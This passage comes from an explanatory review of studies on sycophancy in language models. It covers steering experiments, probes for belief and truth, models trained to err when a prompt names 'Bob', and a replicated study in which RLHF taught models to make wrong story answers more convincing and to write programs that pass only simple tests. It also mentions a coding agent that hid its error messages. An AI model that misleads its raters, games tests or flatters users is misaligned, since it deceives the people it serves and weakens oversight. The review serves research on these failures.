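Steering along one direction mainly changed the corresponding behaviour. For example, steering Qwen3-30B towards false agreement made it accept wrong sums without making it praise users more. The unsteered model hardly ever agreed with a mistake on these easy questions, so the experiment shows that the network can produce the behaviours separately but doesn't show what normally triggers them.

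The split between true and false agreement supports Pandey's view that models detect errors. If models agreed by the same process whether or not the user was right, one might expect a single direction for agreement. But the two kinds of agreement differ by definition in whether the claim is true, so the later layers may be representing truth alongside agreement.

Shapira and colleagues likewise found no consistent evidence that factual agreement shares a mechanism with excessive praise for users' work or validation of their views. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues steered models' assumptions about users, emotional validation changed far more consistently than factual errors did. A model of what the reader wants may therefore explain the praise for the student's essay better than it explains the agreement about Sydney.

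### What somebody believes and what is true

To pass the disagreement test, a network must represent both that a person believes something and that the belief is false. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues looked for both representations in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They gave models short stories in which a character might be mistaken. Using simple probes, they could decode from the models' activations whether a belief was true from the character's point of view and, separately, whether it was true given everything in the story. Changing these representations substantially changed how well the models reasoned about the characters.

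This is good evidence that language models can distinguish the two, as the third account would predict for a network trained on human stories. But the characters weren't judging the model.

Mallen and colleagues came closer to a human simulator in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name Bob, and to answer correctly otherwise. Even when a model gave Bob's wrong answer, probes in its middle layers could usually recover the right one. The best method closed 89% of the gap between prompts with Bob and prompts without him. So a model's answers can match a mistaken person's while its activations still contain the correct ones. But the researchers trained this behaviour deliberately, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces it. "Bob" may also have just triggered a different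 rule, without the model attributing beliefs to anyone.

The evidence on real users comes from separate studies. Chen and colleagues found a signal for the user's opinion in versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, and Pandey found a signal for error in closely related versions of the same models. Nobody in these studies measured both signals on the same prompt, or checked whether the opinion signal also predicts the user's other reactions, as it should if it represents the user's belief.

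### Wrong answers that convince people

Training on approval might also teach a model to make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this by having a model either answer a question about a long story and argue for its answer, or write a program. For the stories, the rewards came from models trained on people's judgements. For the programs, the team rewarded those that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

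People then had three minutes to judge the answer to each story question and ten to judge each program. They approved more answers after training than before, but barely more of the answers were correct. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
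| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test that a person wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

A model could do this whether or not it predicts what people check, because a program that handles simple cases will pass simple tests, whoever writes them. The reward is enough to explain the change, as it was with the coding agent that hid its error messages.

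Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the story results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later replication attempt published on ICLR Blogposts. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it couldn't reward accuracy, and persuasiveness was almost the only thing left to learn. When they reran the original setup, the trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

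With full stories, a newer Llama model and a few other changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the difference but not all of it. They reran only the version with the general reward and didn't repeat the study with people. Part of the programming data was also cut short, though less severely.

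Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that such cuts are common in training software and that people with little time can't check long texts either. The second point is fair, because real raters sometimes judge without the facts. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice, and developers would normally try to give a model enough text to answer the question.

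The missing text also changes what the result means for the first account. Without it, the model couldn't have known the right answer to most of the story questions, so it wasn't concealing one but had learned to sound convincing when it didn't know.

### Informing and pleasing at the same time

Much of this evidence treats telling the truth and pleasing someone as alternatives, but people usually do some of each. Yoon and colleagues built a mathematical model of polite speech to describe how, and Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, fitted it to language models. In its simplest form, a speaker gives each possible remark a value:

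value = φ × log P(truth | remark) + (1 − φ) × expected pleasure

P(truth | remark) is the chance that a listener who hears the remark will infer what the speaker thinks. The expected pleasure is the average rating the listener will infer. The weight φ ranges from 0, for a speaker who only wants to please, to 1, for a speaker who only wants to inform.

Suppose someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five. The table shows what the baker would infer from three remarks, using invented but plausible numbers.

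| Remark | Chance of inferring one star | Average stars inferred | Value at φ = 1 | Value at φ = 0.5 | Value at φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 80% | 1.2 | −0.22 | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| "Not amazing" | 25% | 2.5 | −1.39 | 0.56 | 2.5 |
| "Amazing" | 1% | 4.9 | −4.61 | 0.15 | 4.9 |

A speaker who only wants to inform says "terrible", and one who only wants to flatter says "amazing". A speaker who gives both goals equal weight slightly prefers "not amazing", which is vague because it reflects both what is true and what the baker would like to hear. People in Yoon and colleagues' experiments also made more indirect remarks about bad work when they were trying to be both informative and kind.

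The full model adds a third aim, to appear honest or kind. The speaker chooses words partly to influence what the listener concludes about the speaker's own priorities. Here φ is the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. It was 0.49 for people told to be informative and 0.37 for people told to be kind.

Murthy and colleagues gave similar scenes to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Models that reasoned before answering projected a stronger preference for informing, by about 0.2 on this scale. The team also trained two open models on different collections of preferences. Training on human judgements that stressed helpfulness and harmlessness generally led to more weight on pleasing than training on a synthetic, more varied collection. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the collection.

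They suggest that a sycophantic model would put a lot of weight on appearing kind and little on informing or actually being kind. They found no strong examples of this. However, the task was narrow, with eight possible remarks and a clearly stated opinion to convey.

Like the first account, the equations describe a speaker who predicts what a listener will infer. But a good fit shows only that a model's choices match the equations. An assistant that tells the student the essay is "not bad" might have worked out how the student would take it, or it might have learned from human writing that tactful tutors say this.
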